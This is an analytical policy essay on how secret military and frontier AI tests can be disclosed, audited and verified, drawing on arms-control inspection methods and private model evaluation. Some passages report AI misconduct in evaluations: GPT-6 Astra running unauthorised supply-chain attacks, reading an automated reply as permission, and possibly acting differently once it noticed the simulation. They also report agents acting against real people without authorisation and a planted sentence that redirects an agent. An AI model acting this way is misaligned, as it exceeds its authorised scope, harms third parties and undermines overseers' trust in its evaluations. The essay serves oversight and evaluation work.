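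Much of what AI finds is never made public. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, but only 126 have led to entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). Some of the rest may be duplicates, trivial flaws or flaws awaiting repair. Cloud companies also often repair flaws on their own servers without requesting a catalogue entry. A company that serves its model over the internet could do the same, and customers who had used the faulty version would not know to check its output.

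The testers should normally tell the vendor about the planted sentence. The American forces depend heavily on commercial models, so they would usually gain more from a repair than from keeping the flaw secret, since an enemy could also find it. The testers can send the vendor the sentence and a record of what the agent did on an unclassified copy, leaving out the network, the mission and the unit, because the details of military use are often more secret than the flaw.

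The argument for silence is stronger if a foreign command relies on the same model and the flaw gives access to its plans. Even then, the officials who decide should include someone who represents civilian users, and a decision to stay silent should lapse after a few months unless they renew it.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend setting up a centre through the Department of Homeland Security where AI developers and security agencies would share information about threats. The centre would give a military laboratory an established place to send such a warning, but it would also hold information about many unrepaired flaws in one place and so would need strong protection.

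### What AI companies would have to report

The Pentagon also needs to hear from vendors. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act to require this. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would apply to companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they have also spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years or use a model from a company that did.

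A covered company would have three deadlines:

- **72 hours** after discovering a security incident that threatens national security, such as the theft of model weights (the internal numbers that make a model work), to report it to the Pentagon.
- **Seven days** after discovering that a vulnerability or a model's worrying behaviour is material, to report that.
- **Every 90 days** at the latest, to certify that the information it has given the Pentagon is still accurate and complete.

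According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), that information would include who can access the weights and occasions when a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting. Banks says foreign adversaries are trying to steal the technology, and Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place".

The seven-day deadline starts only when the company discovers that the problem is material, so a company that takes two months to reach that view could still report on time. The certification partly makes up for this, since a company that had held back a serious flaw might have to sign a false statement within three months. Regulations could also set a time limit for deciding whether a problem is material.

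After a 72-hour notice, the Secretary of Defense would have seven days to inform the armed services committees, so Congress could hear of a theft within ten days of its discovery. The bill seems to set no such reporting requirement for vulnerabilities that do not pose an acute risk. It also appears to create no matching duty for the Pentagon to warn a company about flaws that Pentagon testers find. The $1 billion threshold would exclude a drone maker that trained its own recogniser on a modest budget, so many of the systems SABER is meant to represent could fall outside the bill.

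The bill is not law. Banks and Gillibrand introduced it as S. 5601 on September 29, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Armed Services Committee. No later action appears to be public. If Congress does not pass it before the next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and senators would have to reintroduce it.

Congress could also add the text to the annual defence bill, but *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) described that bill's future as uncertain in mid-November. Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed voluntary guidance for AI contractors on insider threats. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment.

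In May, a House subcommittee proposed a broader measure in its draft for the defence bill. It would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including those found in testing, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). Troops, civilian staff and contractors could make protected disclosures, and the programme would have procedures for classified material. This could help a tester whose superiors had removed a finding from every version of a report. But the draft would protect contractors only from punishment "on the basis of that report alone", so an agency that wanted to end the contract could look for another reason.

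Committees may find it harder to get answers directly from vendors. On November 20, 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. Contractors could lose their contracts if they refuse and face contempt of Congress charges if they obey, according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026).

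The White House says it is protecting executive privilege, which lets a president keep internal deliberations confidential. *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that presidents of both parties have relied on it. Representative Jamie Raskin called the order "blatantly unlawful", and the courts may have to decide. A recogniser's detection rate is not obviously part of a president's deliberations, but a vendor with a large contract may prefer not to contest the claim. A committee that suspected it had been given too mild a version of a finding would then have one fewer way to check.

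### Too much secrecy or too little

The history of the test office's annual reports gives some support to both sides of the argument about overclassification. If the office writes only a public report, it must either publish a sensitive detail or omit it, unless it sends the detail to Congress separately. A restricted version, such as the one from January 2022, can therefore give legislators more information. But it also makes it easier to keep embarrassing details from the public, particularly when the service that bought the weapon decides what counts as CUI.

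As a safeguard, officials could mark each place where they removed something from the public version and explain why. A note that they had removed a detection range would reveal little, and if they had also removed the number of test runs, a note would let readers question that. Officials would sometimes have to leave out the note too, because knowing that something was removed can be a clue.

Pentagon leaders agree that the department's classification system works badly. In an October 5, 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that outdated procedures cause incorrect classifications, keep data from people who need it, delay the release of important information and erode public trust. An Air Force notice in August described high error rates, frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

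Feinberg ordered a small trial of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools. The trial is to start within six months, and if it succeeds, ACME will become the Pentagon's single reference for original classification decisions, which specially authorised officials have made until now.

Wallin told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce both the underprotection of information, which can expose a plan or a capability, and its overprotection, which can keep it from allies who need it. He thought that most information was not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But he warned that AI could misclassify material faster than people do, and that an enemy might obtain that material from an ally with weaker security.

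If software reviewed the whole backlog and wrongly cleared even one page in 10,000, it would release 14,000 sensitive pages. People make such mistakes too, so the Pentagon should compare ACME with them. ACME and several officials could independently classify the same documents, including some that the developers had never seen. Testers could then count separately how often ACME and each official gave too much or too little protection, because a single accuracy score would not distinguish withholding a harmless page from releasing a dangerous one.

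The trial should also include combinations of items. ACME might correctly mark the vendor's advertisement, the training schedule and the average detection rate as harmless and still miss what they reveal together. If it can find such combinations, it could help officials release more, because they would no longer have to withhold a document in case it revealed something sensitive when combined with another. It would also become a very attractive target, since an enemy could use a complete record of what the Pentagon classifies, and why, to work out where to look.

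## Independent review by people cleared to see the system

A public report that leaves out how to defeat a drone also leaves out much of what readers need to judge the test. Governments can partly compensate by letting people outside the programme see the full results and publish a judgement. How far readers can trust that judgement depends on who chose the reviewers, what they saw, and what would have happened to them if they had objected.

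### Who can check a secret test

The table compares the main American reviewers, along with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Reviewer | Who appoints and pays them | What they may see | What they may publish | Can they stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Voters elect the members, and Congress pays them and their staff | Classified findings, with tighter limits for the most secret programmes | Hearings, reports and minority views, usually without classified details | Only if Congress as a whole refuses money or changes the law |
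| GAO, Congress's audit office | The president appoints its head with the Senate's consent, and Congress pays | Agency records, by legal right, except some intelligence material | Reports, after the agency has identified what is secret | No |
| Pentagon inspector general | The president appoints, the Senate confirms, and Congress provides the money | Most Pentagon records, unless the Secretary blocks an inquiry on security grounds | Reports, with secret parts removed | No |
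| Government evaluation institutes | The government department they belong to | Models that developers agree to share, and any that are publicly available | Results, within the limits of secrecy and their agreements with developers | No |
| Federally funded research centres | A sponsoring agency | Whatever the sponsor's work requires, including secrets | What the sponsor clears | No |
| Cleared outside experts | Usually the agency that wants advice | What the agency shows them | What the agency clears | No |

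Members of Congress need no security clearance, which makes them more independent than any other reviewer. For a few special access programmes, however, the Secretary of Defense can limit briefings to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. Those members may then have no engineer on their staff to consult about a recogniser's test results.

The inspector general works inside the department but reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary. If the Secretary blocks an audit, the inspector general has to tell Congress within 30 days, though legislators may not learn what the audit would have found.

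AISI belongs to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the standards agency NIST. Both mainly test commercial models. The British department said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI's first report on trends in AI was not intended to make policy recommendations. An institute that only measures can avoid some political fights, but someone else then has to act on its findings.

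### What auditors have found in military AI

The Pentagon's inspector general found in *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data and Technology* (2020) that military organisations and contractors working on AI projects did not consistently enforce strong passwords or check their networks for unusual activity. The published report describes these lapses and recommends, among other things, a security classification guide for AI data.

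In *Status of Developing and Acquiring Capabilities for Weapon Systems* (2022), GAO counted at least 685 AI projects in the Pentagon's inventory and reported that most of the capabilities meant for combat were still in development. GAO later reviewed the Navy's autonomous systems and concluded that the Navy needed to improve how it develops them. Cleared readers received that conclusion 15 months before the public did.

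These reviews examined management, and none tested whether a recogniser could be fooled. An auditor who confirms that a laboratory followed its test plan has not shown that the plan was good. The reviews still matter for security, because an intruder who guesses a weak password may be able to poison training data.

Auditors could examine the tests more closely without becoming AI specialists. They could compare the draft report with the final one, check every excluded run against the exclusion rules, and watch the recordings of 20 runs chosen at random. If the testers had recorded the wrong outcome in a tenth of their runs, a sample of 20 would have almost a 90% chance of including at least one error.

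### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of commercial AI models. Models above a certain threshold become "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director decides which ones qualify after consulting other officials. The voluntary 30 days of early government access apply to these models. The trusted partners who get access next may include companies that run critical infrastructure.

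The order does not name CAISI, and it gives CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role, which was added late. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, the main changes from a rejected May draft were to bring in the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees NIST, and to cut the access period from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

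This is a large shift from President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. According to RAND, the memorandum made CAISI's predecessor at NIST the government's main contact for AI companies and directed it to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models. It also called for classified evaluations of chemical and biological dangers. CAISI still tests models under voluntary agreements, but the 2026 order gives the NSA the most important decision.

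The NSA knows far more than NIST about how hostile states attack networks, which is a good reason to involve it. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides whether each model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluations, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess.

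The public cannot tell how well the process works, because the White House has not published it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials met the August 1 deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend, but it is harder to see why the rules for taking part or the number of models tested should also be secret.

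The order also says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a developer can therefore decline to take part, and that 30 days may be too short to find some risks. In practice, the government has more influence over releases than the order suggests. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to around 20 organisations at the government's request, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. No published rule specifies what result would lead the government to hold up a model.

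### Dangerous abilities and fitness for use

The order's benchmark measures whether a model could do serious harm, so a high score is a warning, whereas a high score on a test of a fielded military system is reassuring because that test measures whether the system does its job safely. The tests also need different set-ups. Testers looking for dangerous abilities remove the safeguards and give the model plenty of time, to see the most it can do, while those testing for the field leave the safeguards on and include the rest of the system, because that is what troops will use.

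AISI's Zero Energy test is an example of the first kind. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and told models to take control of its research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

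AISI published its result with caveats that show the test was easier than its description as "hardened" implies. Nobody was defending the network during the attack, some of its Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

An officer choosing a model to summarise intelligence would learn almost nothing from Zero Energy about whether the summaries are accurate. The officer would learn something about the risk of an enemy using a similar model to attack the network, and about how carefully to restrict the model's own access. By contrast, a drone's recogniser could never qualify as a covered frontier model, because it has no cyber capabilities, but it could still lead someone to bomb the wrong lorry.

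The order covers weapons differently, by telling officials to prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems, which include equipment integral to a weapon, as the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* explains. Keeping intruders out of a drone's computer is only part of making sure the drone works. The broader duty to test AI comes from Trump's memorandum on AI in national security, which Klare (2026) discusses alongside the order in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. A commercial model that the armed forces adopt may therefore need both kinds of test.

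### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, has shown how an agency can share part of a secret so that a company can act on it. Its staff spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They then listed signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons development, and wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, software that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless.

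Anthropic could not show the NNSA its users' conversations, so it invented test prompts, and the NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

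A reader can work out more from these figures. All the errors were missed concerning prompts, so if s is the share of prompts that were concerning:

0.052 × s = 0.038, so s ≈ 0.73

Of the 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and about 80 were harmless. The classifier flagged none of the harmless ones, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 3.7% on its false-alarm rate. The classifier could wrongly flag as many as 370 of 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics and still be consistent with the test. That limit applies only to conversations like the invented ones. When Anthropic used the classifier on real conversations, it wrongly flagged some about events in the Middle East. A further step, which summarised flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless.

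Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic and see that the test was small, but they cannot check whether the NNSA's list covers the most dangerous questions without knowing the secrets that the NNSA left out. They have to rely on the NNSA's judgement, which the public knows mainly through a company with a product to promote. The NNSA could help by publishing its own short statement of what it did and did not check.

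### The Astra result

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra gives outsiders more information. Before the model's release, AISI ran it as an agent in simulated security tests with its cyber classifiers switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. Such attacks spread through software that other people use. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

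The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If AISI ran each model equally often, the smallest number of runs that fits both percentages is 48 per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Fisher's exact test then gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.006, and more runs with the same percentages would make it smaller.

Readers can also look for weaknesses in the design. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. But even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked others. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, since Astra may have noticed signs that nothing was real and acted differently as a result.

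The result is especially useful because it can be compared with the developer's own account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and reports about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Both results could be right, since a model may behave better in everyday programming and worse in a security exercise where attacking is part of the job. But a customer who read only OpenAI's summary would not know to worry about tasks that involve attacking, and a military customer is more likely than most to use a model for them.

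AISI could not stop the release. OpenAI published its card on September 3, and AISI published its result on September 28, according to AISI's list of updates. For the 25 days in between, anyone choosing the model based on published evidence lacked the most relevant finding.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

In principle, a legal review can stop a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy. The reviewers are normally government lawyers, often in the ministry that wants the weapon.

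The lawyers reviewing an AI weapon need to know whether troops can direct it at a military target and limit its effects on civilians. They can't judge this from an overall accuracy figure. Suppose a recogniser finds 90% of missile launchers and mistakes 2% of civilian lorries for launchers. In a district with 5 launchers and 1,000 lorries, it would on average find 4.5 launchers and mistake 20 lorries for launchers, so about four in five of its reports would be wrong. On a desert airfield with 5 launchers and 10 lorries, more than 95% of its reports would be right. The lawyers might approve the weapon for the airfield and forbid its use in the district without further checks.

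The lawyers therefore need error rates for civilian objects as well as for targets, in the places where the forces intend to use the weapon. They also need results from trials with real operators, because a human check protects civilians only if people have the time and information to catch errors. An enemy might also alter civilian vehicles so that the recogniser classifies them as military. Lawyers generally assess a weapon's normal expected use, and how far that includes an enemy's tricks is debatable, but ignoring an attack that a red team has already carried out would be hard to justify. The lawyers should also review the weapon again after a significant update.

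States rarely publish these reviews, and Article 36 does not require them to. If a published review forbade a weapon's use in certain conditions, an enemy would learn which conditions to create. Governments also treat legal advice as confidential, and a review that recorded doubts could be used against them in court if the weapon later killed civilians. Some states, including Britain, have published descriptions of their procedures. Outsiders can learn from these what a review should contain, but not whether the lawyers ever saw a red team's findings.

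A government could publish the date of a legal review, the software version it covered, whether the lawyers saw data from independent testers, and whether the lawyers attached conditions. None of this would reveal how to defeat the weapon. A date before the first operational test would suggest that the lawyers had approved the weapon based on the developer's promises.

### Do cleared reviewers become dependent?

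A common objection to all these arrangements is that reviewers come to depend on the institution they review. It supplies their access, and often their money and their next job. After years of working with its staff, they can also come to share its outlook, even if nobody pressures them. Outsiders can't easily detect this, because the evidence that would expose a lenient review is secret.

The objection has some support. In 2002 DARPA stopped funding JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on secret projects, after the group refused new members chosen by DARPA. JASON kept its right to select its own members, and another Pentagon office took over the funding, but a group without its reputation might have given in. When Hegseth ended contractor support for the Pentagon's test office, the research centre that managed the office's data could not prevent it.

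That case also exposes a gap in the Federation of American Scientists' proposal. The research centres it would use are independent of AI developers, but several are sponsored by the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. Federal rules limit each sponsoring agreement to five years before renewal, so if one of these centres criticised the NSA's benchmark, it would have to seek renewal from the Pentagon within five years. Sending the centre's full assessment to the NSA and the congressional intelligence committees at the same time would reduce this problem, because nobody could then soften it unnoticed.

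Fixed terms help most when they are long and cannot be renewed. GAO's head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her. Inspectors general have no fixed term, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate those who had sued. Terms can also be too short for outside experts, since a reviewer who leaves after two years may have only just learned how the system works.

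Rights of access matter because a reviewer who can be shut out has a reason to soften its criticism. GAO can demand records by law. AISI and CAISI need developers' consent to see an unreleased model, and the Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company's own account, reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that worked about half the time. If an agreement let the evaluator publish after a fixed delay, readers could more easily interpret a decision not to publish.

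AISI's record is some evidence that evaluators who depend on developers for access are not always lenient. It published the Astra result even though it will want access to OpenAI's next model. It also disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and called the behaviour new and worthy of attention. But outsiders do not know what AISI has chosen not to publish. AISI also tests products that the British government did not build, whereas an institute inside a defence ministry would embarrass its own employer if it disclosed failures.

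Publishing dissent may be the easiest safeguard to add. Congressional committees already print the views of members who disagree with the majority. A panel of cleared experts could likewise put its arguments in a classified annex and publish the vote: "Two of the nine members judged the testing inadequate." An enemy would gain very little from that sentence, but a legislator would know which two members to call. The panel should be able to publish the vote without the agency's approval, because the agency could otherwise remove it as sensitive.

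None of these safeguards makes a reviewer fully independent, since the executive branch grants clearances and can withdraw them. It makes more sense to use several reviewers who depend on different people. An auditor paid by Congress, a research centre paid by the Pentagon and an allied government's institute could all be wrong about a drone, but they are less likely to be lenient for the same reason. Their agreement would add little if all three saw only the programme's own summary, so at least one should work from the raw test data.

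## Proving a test result to people who may not see the system

Cleared reviewers can vouch for a secret test only to people who trust them. A foreign government would probably not accept an American panel's word that a drone had passed, and some Americans would not either. Arms-control inspectors face a harder problem, because they must satisfy a suspicious government about weapons whose design they are not allowed to learn. Researchers have begun to apply ideas similar to those used in arms-control inspections to commercial AI, but no public test of a military AI system appears to have used them.

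### Managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. The site may hold secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, so the inspectors and their hosts negotiate what the inspectors will see, a process called managed access. According to the convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the hosts may clear away papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. They can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all.

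In return, the hosts must give access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival and make every reasonable effort to show that whatever they covered has nothing to do with the suspicion. They might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. They may protect national security but may not use it as an excuse to hide a violation.

A red-team laboratory could receive visitors on similar terms. It could cover the screens that show detection rates, show visitors the test plan and the rules for excluding runs, and let them watch recordings they pick at random. The comparison is imperfect because chemical inspectors look for banned substances and can ignore everything else, whereas a recording that proves a run was realistic may also show what defeats the drone.

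No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, so the best evidence about managed access at a weapons site comes from exercises. Norway and the United Kingdom describe one in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). In 2010, Norwegians played inspectors from an invented country at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The British hosts had orders to put security first and to help only when asked. They withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors therefore could not judge whether their seals would hold or whether the hosts could fool a radiation detector, and they left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantling process.

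The two governments concluded that both sides should agree on procedures and definitions well before a visit. For an AI laboratory, the definitions would include what counts as a run and as a failure.

### Information barriers

An information barrier is an instrument, with rules for using it, that measures something secret but displays only an agreed, unclassified result, such as a green or red light. Britain and Norway built one that measures the gamma radiation from plutonium and shows inspectors only whether the ratio of two isotopes exceeds an agreed threshold. They tested the instrument on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, then improved the analysis and tested it on standard samples in 2014.

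The hosts worry that such a box secretly stores the measurement, and the inspectors worry that someone has rigged the green light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, add that once the parties set a threshold, the hosts know exactly which kinds of cheating will pass. A drone maker that knows the pass mark and the test conditions is in much the same position.

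### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Glaser and colleagues proposed avoiding the secret measurement. They drew on zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that both hold the same number without revealing that number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a random number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that each pair matches, so he can be fairly confident that the tenth does too. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets. If each bag holds 37 marbles and each bucket already held 412, Bob counts 449 in both and knows that the bags held the same number, but not what it was.

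In a warhead inspection, a source fires neutrons through the object, and detectors behind it count how many get through. The counts form a picture of the inside, much like an X-ray, so the inspector must not see them. In the three researchers' 2014 paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, the host preloads each detector with 5,000 − x counts, where x is the number a genuine warhead should add at that position. A genuine warhead therefore brings every detector to about 5,000, whatever x is.

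In this invented example, someone has removed material from the fake, so more neutrons reach the second detector:

| Detector | Preload | Genuine item adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 1,900 | 3,100 | 5,000 | 3,700 | 5,600 |
| 3 | 4,100 | 900 | 5,000 | 900 | 5,000 |

Neutron counts vary randomly, typically by about the square root of the total, which is 71 here. An excess of 600 is far too large to be chance. The preload also varies randomly, and when the neutron count is added to it, the total varies in the same way as any count that averages 5,000, so the inspector learns nothing from the noise either.

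A cheating host could prepare a preload that suits the fake. If the second detector started with 1,300 counts instead of 1,900, the fake's 3,700 would bring the total to the expected 5,000. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, one for a warhead that the inspector accepts as genuine and one for the item under test. The inspector then chooses at random which set goes with which object. If the inspector swaps them, the genuine warhead produces 1,300 + 3,100 = 4,400 and the fake produces 1,900 + 3,700 = 5,600. If the host prepares both sets for the fake, the genuine warhead produces 4,400 whatever the inspector chooses.

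The host therefore has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round and about a 3% chance over five. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, give the inspector's confidence after five rounds as 95%. They also simulated small changes, including the removal of 543 grams of tungsten, 7% of the total, from one part of the object.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the 2014 paper's method experimentally in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. They arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a hood and placed seven detectors behind them. The detectors were tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they had no electronics that someone could rig or bug. For each arrangement of cubes, the team added up the bubbles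 from ten exposures, with a target total of 1,191 in each detector.

The matching arrangement passed. Its counts differed from the target by an amount that chance would equal or exceed 47% of the time. Three altered arrangements failed overwhelmingly. For a fourth, in which the team replaced one steel cube with aluminium, the corresponding probability was 1.3%. If the parties had agreed to reject anything below 1%, this fake would have passed. A limit of 5% would have caught it, but would also have rejected one genuine item in twenty. Longer exposures would help, since four times as many bubbles would roughly double the difference relative to the noise.

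The experiment is evidence that the measurement works, but it was not a full inspection. The team used no nuclear material and tested the objects from one angle with neutrons of one energy. For an inspection of ten items including the reference, Philippe and colleagues calculated that a cheating host might escape detection 19% of the time. The host's best plan is to present nine fakes with nine matching preloads. The inspector's random choice pairs everything correctly one time in ten, and the calculation assumes that the measurement misses a tenth of the remaining cases: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A second independent round would cut the chance of escape to under 4%.

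Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories, found a more basic limit: the method proves only that objects are alike. Ten empty containers would match one another perfectly, so the reference must be a real warhead. Glaser and his co-authors suggested taking the reference warhead from a deployed missile, assuming that no country would put a dummy there, but someone would then have to guard that warhead between inspections. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), which tested another way to compare warheads, also acknowledges that every such measurement depends on an authentic reference.

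### A private test of an AI model

AI evaluators and model owners have secrets to keep from each other. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that owners guard a model's weights because training is expensive and because a stolen model could endanger national security. Evaluators guard their questions so that developers cannot train on them. A private test protects both in four steps:

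1. The owner computes a fingerprint of the model and publishes it. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same one.
2. The evaluator does the same for the test items, the scoring program and the pass mark, which prevents anyone from changing them after seeing the result.
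3. A computer runs the test in a way that neither side can observe or alter.
4. The evaluator publishes the score together with the fingerprints and evidence that the computer really ran those files.

A fingerprint hides the contents of a large file well, but people can sometimes work out the contents of a short file by guessing. If the file contained only a whole-number pass mark from 0% to 100%, anyone could compute all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matched. The evaluator should therefore add a long random number to the file before computing its fingerprint.

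The third step can use a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents the computer's owner cannot inspect or alter. Both sides encrypt their files and send them to the enclave. The enclave calculates the fingerprints, runs the test and uses a key built into the chip to sign a statement of what it ran. Anyone who trusts the chip's maker can check the signature.

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip. The owner runs the model on its own computers and produces a mathematical proof that the model with the published fingerprint gave these answers to these questions. But the owner normally has to see the questions, so the evaluator should send them only after the owner has committed to the model, and should not count on reusing them.

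### What has run, and what it cost

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran three standard tests on Meta's Llama-3.1 in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The enclave used ordinary processors rather than GPUs, the chips that usually run AI models. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of its own commercial model in enclaves with GPUs. The testers were AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

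*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares an existing system, zkLLM, with a faster method based on spot checks. *NanoZK* (2026) generates a separate cryptographic proof for each layer of a model.

| Source | Method | Model | Time | Price or size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Enclave without GPUs | Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 15 hours for 100,000 tokens (word pieces) | $5.80 |
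| OpenMined | Enclaves with GPUs | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, size not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds to prove one run, 2.4 to check it | 183 kB |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Spot checks | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 6 milliseconds to commit, 12 to check | 3.4 MB |
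| *NanoZK* | Proof for each layer | Small layers, up to 768 values wide | 6.3 seconds for one of a layer's two main parts | Under 4 kB per part |

Schnabl and colleagues generated the same 100,000 tokens on an ordinary GPU in about eight minutes for $0.12, so the private test cost 48 times as much. Most of the difference came from running without a GPU, since the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. The team expects an enclave with a GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use. They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed copy scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, while a fuller version on the GPU scored 58.9%. The signed score was therefore accurate only for the compressed copy, which few customers would use.

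Google's test was more realistic than an earlier trial because both the model and the test questions were secret. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the earlier trial, which involved Anthropic and staff of Britain's AI Security Institute but used public data and GPT-2, an old public model. NIST is also working with OpenMined on tests of this kind.

But in 2025 researchers broke the protections of several widely used enclaves by attaching cheap equipment to servers they could physically reach. Evaluators therefore still have to trust whoever guards the machine. Google's enclaves ran in its own cloud, so evaluators had to trust the company whose model they were testing. A military laboratory testing a drone should not leave the machine in the sole custody of the drone's programme.

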